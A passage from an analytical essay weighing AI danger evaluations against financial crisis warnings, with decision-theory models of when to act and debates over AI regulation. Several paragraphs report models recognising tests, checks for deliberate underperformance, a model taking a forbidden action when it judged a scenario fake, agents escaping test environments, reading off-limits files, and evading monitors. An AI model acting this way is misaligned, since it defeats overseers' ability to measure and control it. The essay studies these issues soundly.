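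Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, based mainly on the opinions of experts who had worked with it. They rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

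The cyber tests work in a similar way. In one, testers give the model 50 groups of crashes from Firefox 147, a version of the web browser whose flaws have since been fixed, and ask it to turn a crash into a working attack. The model gets five attempts at each group. Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98 percent, compared with 52 percent for Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so these figures overstate how often the model could break into a real user's computer.

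Despite the 98 percent result, Anthropic did not put Mythos 5.1 in its higher risk tier for cyber attacks. That tier requires a model to run whole operations by itself and to develop new methods of attack. Anthropic had not seen Mythos 5.1 develop new methods, although it thought the model was getting closer. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier for manipulation. Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive because the people the model had to influence were simulated and the test had probably become too easy.

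These are reasonable grounds, but an AI company has a product to sell and decides what a score means after seeing it. Greenwood and colleagues' red zone begins when debt and share prices grow by stated amounts, regardless of how anyone interprets the result.

### How tests miss dangers

A model might do better than its test results show if it had more time, better tools or better instructions. Sometimes the difference is small. In a test that divides a software attack into 16 stages, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 reached 11.8 stages on average, and 12.6 when the testers' software told it to keep going each time it gave up early. Instructions mattered more in tests of whether a model could carry out a harmful task without a monitoring system noticing, where an automated search for better instructions markedly raised the success rate of almost every model.

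*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that people taking the RNA test had two to ten times the model's resources. People could spend two to three hours on the test, and specialists in this field earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The model had two hours and a text allowance worth about $50. Anthropic's own results suggest that these limits mattered. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 up to 24 hours, twice the text allowance and eight graded attempts by an earlier model to learn from, it improved on every measure.

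The expert ratings may also be too low, because the experts mostly used the version without refusal training, which Anthropic suspects has somewhat worse judgment than the finished model. Poor judgment was a main reason for deciding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, so Anthropic says it is modestly less confident in that decision.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. It might hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Economists don't have this problem with lending figures, which don't change when someone examines them.

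It is hard to know how often models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic scored how much Mythos 5.1 speculated about being tested in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and found a level similar to that of earlier models. The company considers such scores useful mainly for comparing models, so they do not show what percentage of tests a model recognises. The scores also reflect only what the model puts into words. Anthropic's researchers therefore used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and found cases in which the model seemed to treat a conversation as a test without saying so.

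In one of these cases the model behaved well towards a simulated user who had become dependent on it. In others it seemed to think the situation was fake and took a forbidden action anyway. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The researchers mostly examined sessions from an early version of the model that other checks had already flagged, so their findings don't show how often it recognises tests either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limits of its analysis that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

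A model that recognises a capability test spoils the result only if it then does worse on purpose. Anthropic had another AI model check 500 sessions from its biology tests and 300 from its cyber tests for deliberate underperformance. The judging model scored none of them above 1 out of 10. This is good evidence against obvious underperformance but weaker evidence against skilful underperformance, because the judging model saw only what the tested model wrote and did.

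Other dangers go unnoticed because nobody tests for them, or because they are rare. Anthropic admits that its simulated sessions include few very long tasks and few groups of AI agents working together. Outside evaluators, not these internal tests, caught the company's recent cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. In one mild case, which occurred in one of thousands of trials, a model read files it should not have had access to. A behaviour that never appears in 4,100 sessions could still occur as often as about once in every 1,400 (at 95 percent confidence), and a popular model has far more conversations than that every day.

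### How tests raise false alarms

A test raises a false alarm when it is easier than the real task. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models try to design DNA that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. The automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and fail designs that would, and Anthropic plans to drop the test.

The best evidence on how far biology exams overstate AI's practical help comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August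 2025. The AI group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

The participants attempted five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

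Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The table gives this result and two estimates that the researchers made afterwards by combining evidence from all five tasks. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
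| Core tasks, combined estimate | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, combined estimate | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but its interval is very wide. On that result alone, AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

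The AI group did better on some other measures. It had a 69 percent success rate in growing cells, compared with 55 percent for the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. It also succeeded about six days earlier on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

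The trial therefore suggests that the models of mid-2025 are unlikely to give beginners a very large benefit, but it does not rule out a doubling. It has little bearing on what a trained biologist could do with the same models, or what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate for these reasons. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

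Those models already beat experts on written biology tests, and the researchers chose them partly for their scores on the virology exam that Anthropic also uses. Judging by this trial, if a government had acted on the exam score alone in 2025, it would have been responding to a danger that was still modest.

### The biology judgments of 2026

The trial tested beginners, so it is most relevant to CB-1. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic decided that three new models had not crossed CB-2. The first was Mythos 5.1, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 later in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes it as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 in the biology and chemistry tests, with several of the same weaknesses.

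One exercise with Mythos 5.1 shows how close these decisions are becoming. Five small teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. A model that makes up for missing expertise is doing part of what CB-2 describes. However, the exercise tested only planning, and Hong and colleagues' participants had the most trouble with laboratory work.

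In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from similar exercises with the newer model, Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without it, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. Yet no team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still saw "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2.

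Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that the model has not crossed CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have changed its mind. He expects somebody will one day find a way around the weaknesses of these models and that their abilities will then jump. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

There is some evidence for sudden jumps. Anthropic combines many test results into one index of general ability. Its models' scores rose fairly steadily until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above that trend. Later models have improved at the old pace from that higher level. Google DeepMind's case for sometimes waiting depends partly on such jumps being unusual, and a single one in several years doesn't refute it. Tests can detect this kind of jump if the company runs them on each new model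 before release. They are much less likely to detect a jump that comes after release, when users discover better ways of working with a model that has already passed.

The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision also agreed with it, but worried that it depended on so few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Anthropic had asked outside organisations to examine the model for some other risks, but had not disclosed any such check on its biology decision. The reviewers thought this level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

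### Forecasting records

Expert forecasts could fill some of the gaps that tests leave, and a few can now be checked against what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts' median forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters'.

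Forecasts of what people would do with AI in a laboratory erred in the opposite direction. Before the results of the biology trial were known, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, 6.6 percent of the internet group and 5.2 percent of the AI group did. The forecast was nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group and about five times the actual rate for the AI group.

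Part of that error arose because the forecasters underestimated how hard the work would be for any beginner, with or without AI. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't show that they were wrong about how much AI would help.

Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a forecaster can be too slow to expect new AI capabilities and too quick to expect practical harm from AI. Correcting only one of these errors could make a forecast less accurate. Nobody has been able to score a forecast of an AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened.

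### The missing record of disasters

The main difference from finance is that there are no past AI catastrophes to test a warning sign against. Greenwood and colleagues could check theirs against 50 financial crises and more than a thousand quiet years, and historians have recorded hundreds of crises in all. Nobody can calculate what share of AI catastrophes a test would have caught, so researchers can measure hit rates only on stand-ins, such as whether exam scores predict success in a laboratory.

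False alarms are also hard to count. Suppose a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards, and nothing bad happens. The outcome looks the same whether the alarm was false or the safeguards worked.

Without a record of disasters there is also no base rate, and a warning about AI depends on it as much as a warning about banks does. The chance that a model which fails a safety test is really dangerous is

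P = hb ÷ (hb + f(1 − b))

where h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of all models that are dangerous. Take an imaginary test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, a flagged model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If one in a thousand is, the chance is less than 1 percent. Two people can accept every test result and still disagree this much about what to do.

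One reply is that near misses are evidence too. After the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its earlier arguments probably still supported "very low". Near misses are harder to dismiss than test scores because they are real events. But nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each disaster, so they are better evidence that a danger exists than of how large it is.

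The other substitute is to test each step separately. If an attack requires five independent steps and an attacker with AI help has a 50 percent chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all five is 3 percent. If the chance for each step rises to 80 percent, the chance of completing all five rises to 33 percent. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore produce a sudden jump in the chance of completing the attack, and someone who tests the steps will have warning of it. Hong and colleagues' results look like an early stage of this process, since the AI group got further through the steps but did not finish more often.

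So the first premise holds for AI, but in a weaker form than for finance. Tests can show that one model is more capable than another and which steps a model still fails at, and a government or company can use this to decide where to tighten precautions. But tests cannot give a probability of disaster comparable to the 45 percent chance of a crisis that economists attach to the red zone. They also cover only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought to test.

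## How sure one must be before acting

A false alarm wastes the resources used on a precaution, and a miss results in the full harm of the disaster. The argument's second premise is that how sure one must be before acting depends on the size of these two losses. A short calculation shows how, and shows that the precaution's effectiveness matters just as much.

### The action threshold

Suppose a warning sign has come on and a government must decide whether to act. Four quantities matter:

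- p is the chance of disaster, given the warning, if nobody acts.
- L is the loss if the disaster happens, after whatever repair is possible.
- C is the cost of acting, which the government pays whether or not a disaster was coming.
- e is the share of the chance of disaster that acting removes, so a tool with an e of 0.5 halves the chance.

If the government waits, its expected loss is pL. If it acts, its expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when

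p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (eL)

The right-hand side of the second version is the action threshold. The rule treats a loss of 20 as 20 times as bad as a loss of 1. A society that fears one large loss more than many small ones can lower the threshold by using a higher L.

Suppose an imaginary danger has a base rate of 4 percent a year, and its warning sign has an 80 percent hit rate and a 20 percent false-alarm rate. In 1,000 years there would be 40 disasters, 32 of them with a warning, and 960 quiet years, 192 of them with a warning. So p, the chance of disaster after a warning, is 32 out of 224, or about 14 percent. In this example, acting costs 1 and the disaster costs 20. The table shows what the government should do with a strong tool and a weak one, and what changes if the base rate is only 1 percent.

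| Base rate | Chance of disaster after a warning | Strong tool (e = 0.5, threshold 10%) | Weak tool (e = 0.1, threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14% | Act | Wait |
| 1% | 4% | Wait | Wait |

The warning sign is equally good in all four cases, but only one case justifies acting. Even in that case, six out of seven warnings are false alarms, but the government should still act because acting saves 1.43 on average and costs 1.

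The rule also explains how Greenspan could suspect a bubble and still not act. He thought C was high and e and L were low. If C is 1, L is 5 and e is 0.1, the threshold is 200 percent, which no probability can reach. The crisis of 2008 showed that L was larger than he had thought. But if L alone rises to 20, the threshold is still 50 percent, slightly more than the 45 percent chance of a crisis that economists attach to the business red zone. These numbers are only illustrative, but a low e may be why Mishkin wanted better tools after 2008 as well as more willingness to act.

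### How much the tool matters

Because the rule multiplies p by e, doubling the effectiveness of the tool helps as much as doubling the chance that the warning is right. In practice, it may be easier to improve the tool. To justify acting with a weak tool, the government in the table with a 4 percent base rate would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20 percent to about 3 percent and still catch 80 percent of disasters. The business red zone had a false-alarm rate of 48 percent when it caught the same share. If the government kept its present warning sign, a tool that removed just over a third of the danger would be enough.

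A tool can be too ineffective to be worth using even when disaster is certain. In this example, that is true of any tool that removes less than 5 percent of the danger. Bernanke similarly doubted that small interest-rate rises would do enough to justify using them.

If acting makes the disaster more likely, e is negative and p × e × L can never exceed C. Acting is then a mistake at any probability, and it does more harm the more likely the disaster already was. The formula for the threshold no longer applies, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. Critics of the Federal Reserve's campaign against speculation in 1928 and 1929 think it made disaster more likely.

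A precaution can also cause a disaster when none was coming. Let a be the chance of that happening. The government should now act only if

p × e × L − (1 − p) × a × L > C

In the one case in the table where acting is the better choice, an a of just 2.5 percent is enough to cancel the whole gain. False alarms outnumber real ones six to one, so the precaution has many more chances to do this kind of damage than to do good.

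### Disasters with no clear limit

For the worst AI dangers, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, nobody can say how large L is. As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If the disaster is a million times as bad as the precaution, and the precaution halves the danger, the threshold is two in a million. No test or forecast can show whether p is above that.

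If L is infinite, any chance of disaster justifies any cost. The same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against every infinite danger that someone can imagine, including dangers that the precautions might create, so the rule is no longer useful. Economists met a version of this problem with climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss can be infinite if the probability of an outcome falls slowly enough as outcomes get worse. William Nordhaus replied that this result requires special assumptions, including that people would give up almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of catastrophe, which they don't do in ordinary life.

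A company can avoid the problem by comparing precautions. Two safeguards against the same disaster have the same p and L, so the company can rank them by how much of the danger each removes per dollar. The ranking helps the company spend a fixed budget well, but the company can't use it to decide how large the budget should be.

A very large loss can also make disagreement about probability matter less. In the earlier example of a hypothetical safety test, one person put the chance that a flagged model was dangerous at 50 percent after the test, and another put it at just under 1 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, they disagree about whether to act. If the disaster does 1,000 times as much harm as the precaution instead of 20 times, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent and both should act.

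### Small moves and large ones

A government usually also has to choose how much to do. In 1967 the American economist William Brainard worked out how far a policymaker should go when nobody knows exactly how strong a tool is. Suppose the policymaker wants to move the economy by an amount T. A step of one unit moves it by m on average, but the true effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of s. The step that makes the average squared error smallest is

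x = (T ÷ m) × 1 ÷ (1 + (s ÷ m)²)

When the policymaker is certain of the tool's strength, s is zero and the best step is the full one, T ÷ m. If s is half of m, the best step is 80 percent of the full step, and if s equals m, it is 50 percent. The best step shrinks as s grows because a larger step magnifies any mistake about the tool's strength. Alan Blinder, vice chair of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, therefore advised policymakers to work out how far policy needs to move and then do less.

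Brainard's result applies only to uncertainty about a tool's effect. Uncertainty about the state of the economy adds the same error whether the step is large or small, so it doesn't change the best step. In his model, a central bank that is unsure how big a bubble is should respond to its best estimate, but one that is unsure what a rate rise does to a bubble should respond less strongly. Brainard also found that a policymaker with several uncertain tools should generally use some of each, because their errors may partly cancel out.

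His argument depends on small steps having proportionately small effects. If Bernanke was right that a small rate rise hardly affects a bubble, a cautious central bank accepts the drawbacks of the rise for almost no benefit.

Robust control, a method that the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted from engineering, can lead to the opposite advice. A policymaker who uses it chooses the step whose worst outcome is least bad, rather than averaging over the possibilities. Suppose a danger measures 10 today and will either stay there or double by next year. Each unit of policy removes one unit of danger, and the total loss is the square of the remaining danger plus the square of the policy used. A policymaker who gives the two possibilities equal odds and minimises the average loss would use 7.5 units, while one who uses robust control would use 10.

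Policymakers can reach this kind of conclusion without focusing on the worst case. In 2002 Ulf Söderström showed that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do better with a stronger response, even if it averages over the possibilities as Brainard did. Robust control also leads to restraint rather than large steps if the worst possibility is that the tool backfires.

How big a step to take depends on what the policymaker is unsure about. With AI, it is unclear how fast the danger is growing and what most policies would do. Governments and companies therefore have most reason to act early and strongly on precautions whose effects they understand well, such as better security against model theft, and to move more gradually with untried laws.

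### When to wait for more evidence

The threshold rule assumes that the government decides only once. If it can also decide next year, with better evidence, waiting may be worth more than the rule implies. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile, because the decision-maker can use what people learn in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher wrote about building on wild land, so their argument favoured protecting the land. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same reasoning to companies deciding whether to invest, where it is a reason to delay spending.

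When a danger is only suspected, irreversible harm is a reason to act now, while an irreversible policy is a reason to wait. We can compare the two using the case in the table where the government should act. Acting immediately in that case gains 0.43 on average. Suppose that proof of whether the danger is real will come within a year, and that the government can then act as cheaply and effectively as it can now, unless the disaster has already struck.

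If the government waits for proof, it never acts on a false alarm. When the danger is real and the proof comes in time, acting saves 10 and costs 1, for a gain of 9. The danger is real one time in seven, so waiting gains an average of about 1.29 times the chance that the proof comes in time. This is more than the average gain of 0.43 from acting immediately, as long as that chance is above one third. The government should therefore often wait, even though the probability of danger is above the action threshold.

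Now suppose that the cost of the precaution is spread evenly over ten years and that the government can drop it after one year if the danger turns out not to be real. A false alarm then costs 0.1 instead of 1, and acting now is the better choice if the chance that a disaster would happen before the danger was proven is more than about 7 percent. Making the policy reversible lowers this threshold from 67 percent to 7 percent, even though the evidence for the danger is the same.

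Google DeepMind gives two reasons for sometimes putting off work on a risk, and both fit this calculation. Acting later may be more effective if hasty precautions tend to backfire, and proof is more likely to come in time if AI capabilities improve gradually. The second reason is weaker for capabilities that might jump, as those of Anthropic's models did in April 2026.

It isn't always obvious which choice keeps more options open. Bommasani and colleagues note in their report for California that early decisions about a technology and its rules can set a course that is hard to change. A badly written law can do this, and so can a delay during which an unsafe practice becomes normal. The report advises writing laws so that their thresholds can be updated, and so that the measure they are based on can be replaced if it stops being useful.

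### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on suspected dangers, and it has weak and strong versions. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version adds little to the threshold rule, which never requires certainty. The strong version requires precautions whenever an activity might cause serious harm, and often makes the people behind the activity prove that it is safe.

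The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to the strong version in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Precautions and inaction carry risks too, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids both of them. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks more than others. For example, they tend to fear dangers that come easily to mind, and to dislike losing what they have more than missing a benefit. In the terms used above, the strong version leaves out C and a.

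Acting against a suspected AI risk could mean losing medical advances and protection against other people's AI systems. Amodei (2026) makes this sort of argument against halting AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which would lose more from a halt than almost anyone, though he does support slowing down.

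Sunstein's objection leaves room for special treatment of catastrophes, and he has defended a narrower principle for them. Under it, a government may guard against the worst outcome when nobody can estimate the probabilities, provided it also counts the costs and risks of the precaution. In 2014 Nassim Taleb and colleagues proposed reserving the precautionary principle for dangers that could cause ruin, meaning harm so widespread that nobody could recover from it. Someone would still have to decide which AI dangers could cause ruin, and people disagree about the evidence for that.

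### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In AI, people debate how much proof to require under the name "evidence-based policy". Casper and colleagues collect several calls for it. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed new kinds of regulation until researchers understand AI's marginal risks, the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

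The demand from Bommasani and his co-authors is close to the threshold rule, because committal policies have a high C and are hard to reverse. Casado is right that L should include only the harm that AI adds. But he sets no limit on how long governments should wait for researchers to measure that harm, and some of it could occur before they do.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using probabilities at all. They say that estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to calculate p, but it is a weaker argument for waiting, because a government that waits is also betting that p is below the threshold.

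Casper and colleagues reply that waiting doesn't produce evidence by itself. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. Companies also have a legal reason not to look too closely, since a plaintiff can use an engineer's written warning in court. Lawyers advise them to be careful about putting such warnings in writing. A period without accidents can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

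They also point out that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article did not originally mention those ties. Readers should know about them, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. The researchers accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules bring in the missing evidence.

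Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models with the government, requiring outside risk assessments, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had at least partly met 14 of the 15. Britain and the United States had fully met only one, by setting up a government institute to study AI.

Casper and colleagues think the downside of a process rule is often negligible. This is convincing for registration, where the worst likely result is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. It is less convincing for outside risk assessments, which take time and skilled staff. Some developers also fear that the information collected will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, but policymakers can misread evidence, as they might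 have done in 2025 with AI models' high scores on biology exams.

More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. In the table, a government with a strong tool should wait if the base rate is 1 percent, because the chance of disaster after one warning is only 4 percent. A second warning from an equally good, independent test would raise that chance to 14 percent, and the government should then act. With the weak tool, it would need three more warnings. Real AI tests are rarely independent, because they can fail for the same reason, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, so a second warning usually raises the chance by less than this.

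The two sides are now closer than their slogans suggest. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) says that policy must help to generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it. It suggests that policymakers look for ways to get evidence faster when experts disagree about a class of risks. The California report, which Newsom himself requested in the month of his veto, also recommends policies that generate evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strong the evidence must be before governments restrict what companies may build or release.

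### Two standards of proof in use

In May 2025 Anthropic applied a low standard of proof when it released Claude Opus 4 under "ASL-3", a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model needed them. But Opus 4 had done clearly better than the previous model on the most important tests, so the company could not rule out the need. It had already begun preparing the safeguards because it expected one of its next models to require them.

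The safeguards included better protection against theft of the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, they also included measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, particularly with tasks that take many steps. The company said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

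The threshold rule supports this decision because the possible loss was enormous, the safeguards affected a narrow range of uses, and Anthropic could withdraw them. But "could not rule out" is a poor standard for burdensome measures. Hardly any test can rule out a danger completely, so a company that applied the standard to every suspicion would never release anything.

A draft law that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress in 2026 sets a much higher standard. Politico published the draft in October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's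 control.

The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A court that followed the text literally would weigh C but not pL.

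The standard is also higher than the one in Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for the government to be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" and did not require the harm to be imminent.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that stopping a model is a substantial power, that the law should guard against its abuse, and that a court could act quickly in an emergency, as it can with dangerous workplaces. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with AI are permanent.

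Blocking a model is far more burdensome than adding safeguards to it, so it should require more proof. But the draft's test still has two faults, one of which is that it requires the danger to be "imminent". AI tests, like financial warnings, are much better at showing that a danger exists than when it will strike. A regulator who could act only on imminent dangers would have to ignore much of the best evidence.

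Anthropic's draft also errs by applying one test to every disaster above a minimum size. Suppose that blocking a model costs $500 million and removes half the danger, because some would-be attackers switch to another model. The action threshold is then 100 percent for a disaster that would cost $1 billion and 1 percent for one that would cost $100 billion. The same standard of proof can't be right for both, and the draft is least suitable for the largest disasters.

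The quality of the evidence would matter too. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the company they examine, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set standards for evaluators. In November Amodei proposed that new laws should include embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of a company's employees. Embedded evaluators would probably give the government better evidence, but lawmakers would still have to specify in the law how much evidence is enough.

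A temporary block would need less proof than a permanent one, because it does less harm and ends unless the government can justify it. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. US workplace law already lets a court order an employer to remove an imminent danger before hearing the employer's side, but for no more than five days. Mowshowitz writes that officials have in practice already taken down one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, without a formal procedure, and that this damaged relations with allies. A formal power with a time limit would let the company challenge the decision quickly. It would also give officials a new threat to use against companies they dislike, a harm that should be counted in C.

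## What acting too early costs

The argument's third premise is that acting early has downsides and can backfire. Interest rates provide the best evidence, because central banks change them often and economists have spent decades estimating the effects. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, until 2013, used such estimates to assess leaning and concluded that it does far more harm than good.

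### Svensson's calculation

Svensson (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind*, examined the effect of a central bank keeping its policy rate one percentage point higher than it otherwise would for a year. In the Riksbank's main model of the economy, unemployment rises by about half a percentage point at its peak, a year and a half after the rate goes up, and then slowly falls back. Four and a half years after the start, it is still 0.16 points higher than it would have been.

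The higher rate makes a crisis less likely by reducing debt. The Riksbank estimates that it lowers inflation-adjusted household debt by about 1 percent within two years. Schularick and Taylor's study links slower debt growth to fewer crises, mostly after a two-year delay. Using their figures, Svensson calculated that the higher rate reduces the chance of a crisis starting in any given quarter by at most 0.04 percentage points. He assumed that a crisis lasts eight quarters, so the chance of being in one is roughly the sum of the chances that one started in each of the last eight quarters. That chance is normally 6.4 percent, and the higher rate reduces it by at most 0.23 percentage points, in quarter 18.

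In this calculation, a crisis adds 5 percentage points to unemployment. Making a crisis 0.23 percentage points less likely therefore lowers expected unemployment by 0.0023 × 5, or about 0.012 points. In the same quarter, the higher interest rate adds 0.16 points. Leaning does the most to prevent a crisis in that quarter, and even then it removes less than 4 percent of the danger. This share is the quantity e in the threshold rule.

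After about six years the gain becomes a small loss. Svensson assumed that a temporary rate rise doesn't change how much people borrow in the long run. Debt that grew slowly at first must then grow faster to return to its old path, and the chance of a crisis goes above normal. Over ten years the rate rise adds 6.9 point-quarters of unemployment (a point-quarter is one extra percentage point for three months) and prevents 0.03.

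These figures treat every point of unemployment as equally bad. Economists usually assume that the harm grows with the square of the extra unemployment, so a rise from 5 points to 6 is much worse than a rise from 0 to 1. This strengthens the case for leaning, because preventing a crisis becomes more valuable. But it also reveals a second cost, which earlier studies, including Svensson's own, had left out: a crisis may hit an economy that leaning has already weakened. In Svensson's example, a crisis comes three years after the rate rise, when unemployment is still 0.3 points higher because of it. In normal times, that adds 0.09 to the squared loss. In a crisis, it raises unemployment from 5 points above normal to 5.3, which adds 3.1, or 34 times as much.

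The table applies the same method to quarter 18.

| Quarter 18 | Without leaning | With leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in a crisis | 6.40% | 6.17% |
| Extra unemployment if there is no crisis | 0 | 0.16 points |
| Extra unemployment in a crisis | 5 points | 5.16 points |
| Expected loss (extra unemployment squared) | 1.60 | 1.67 |

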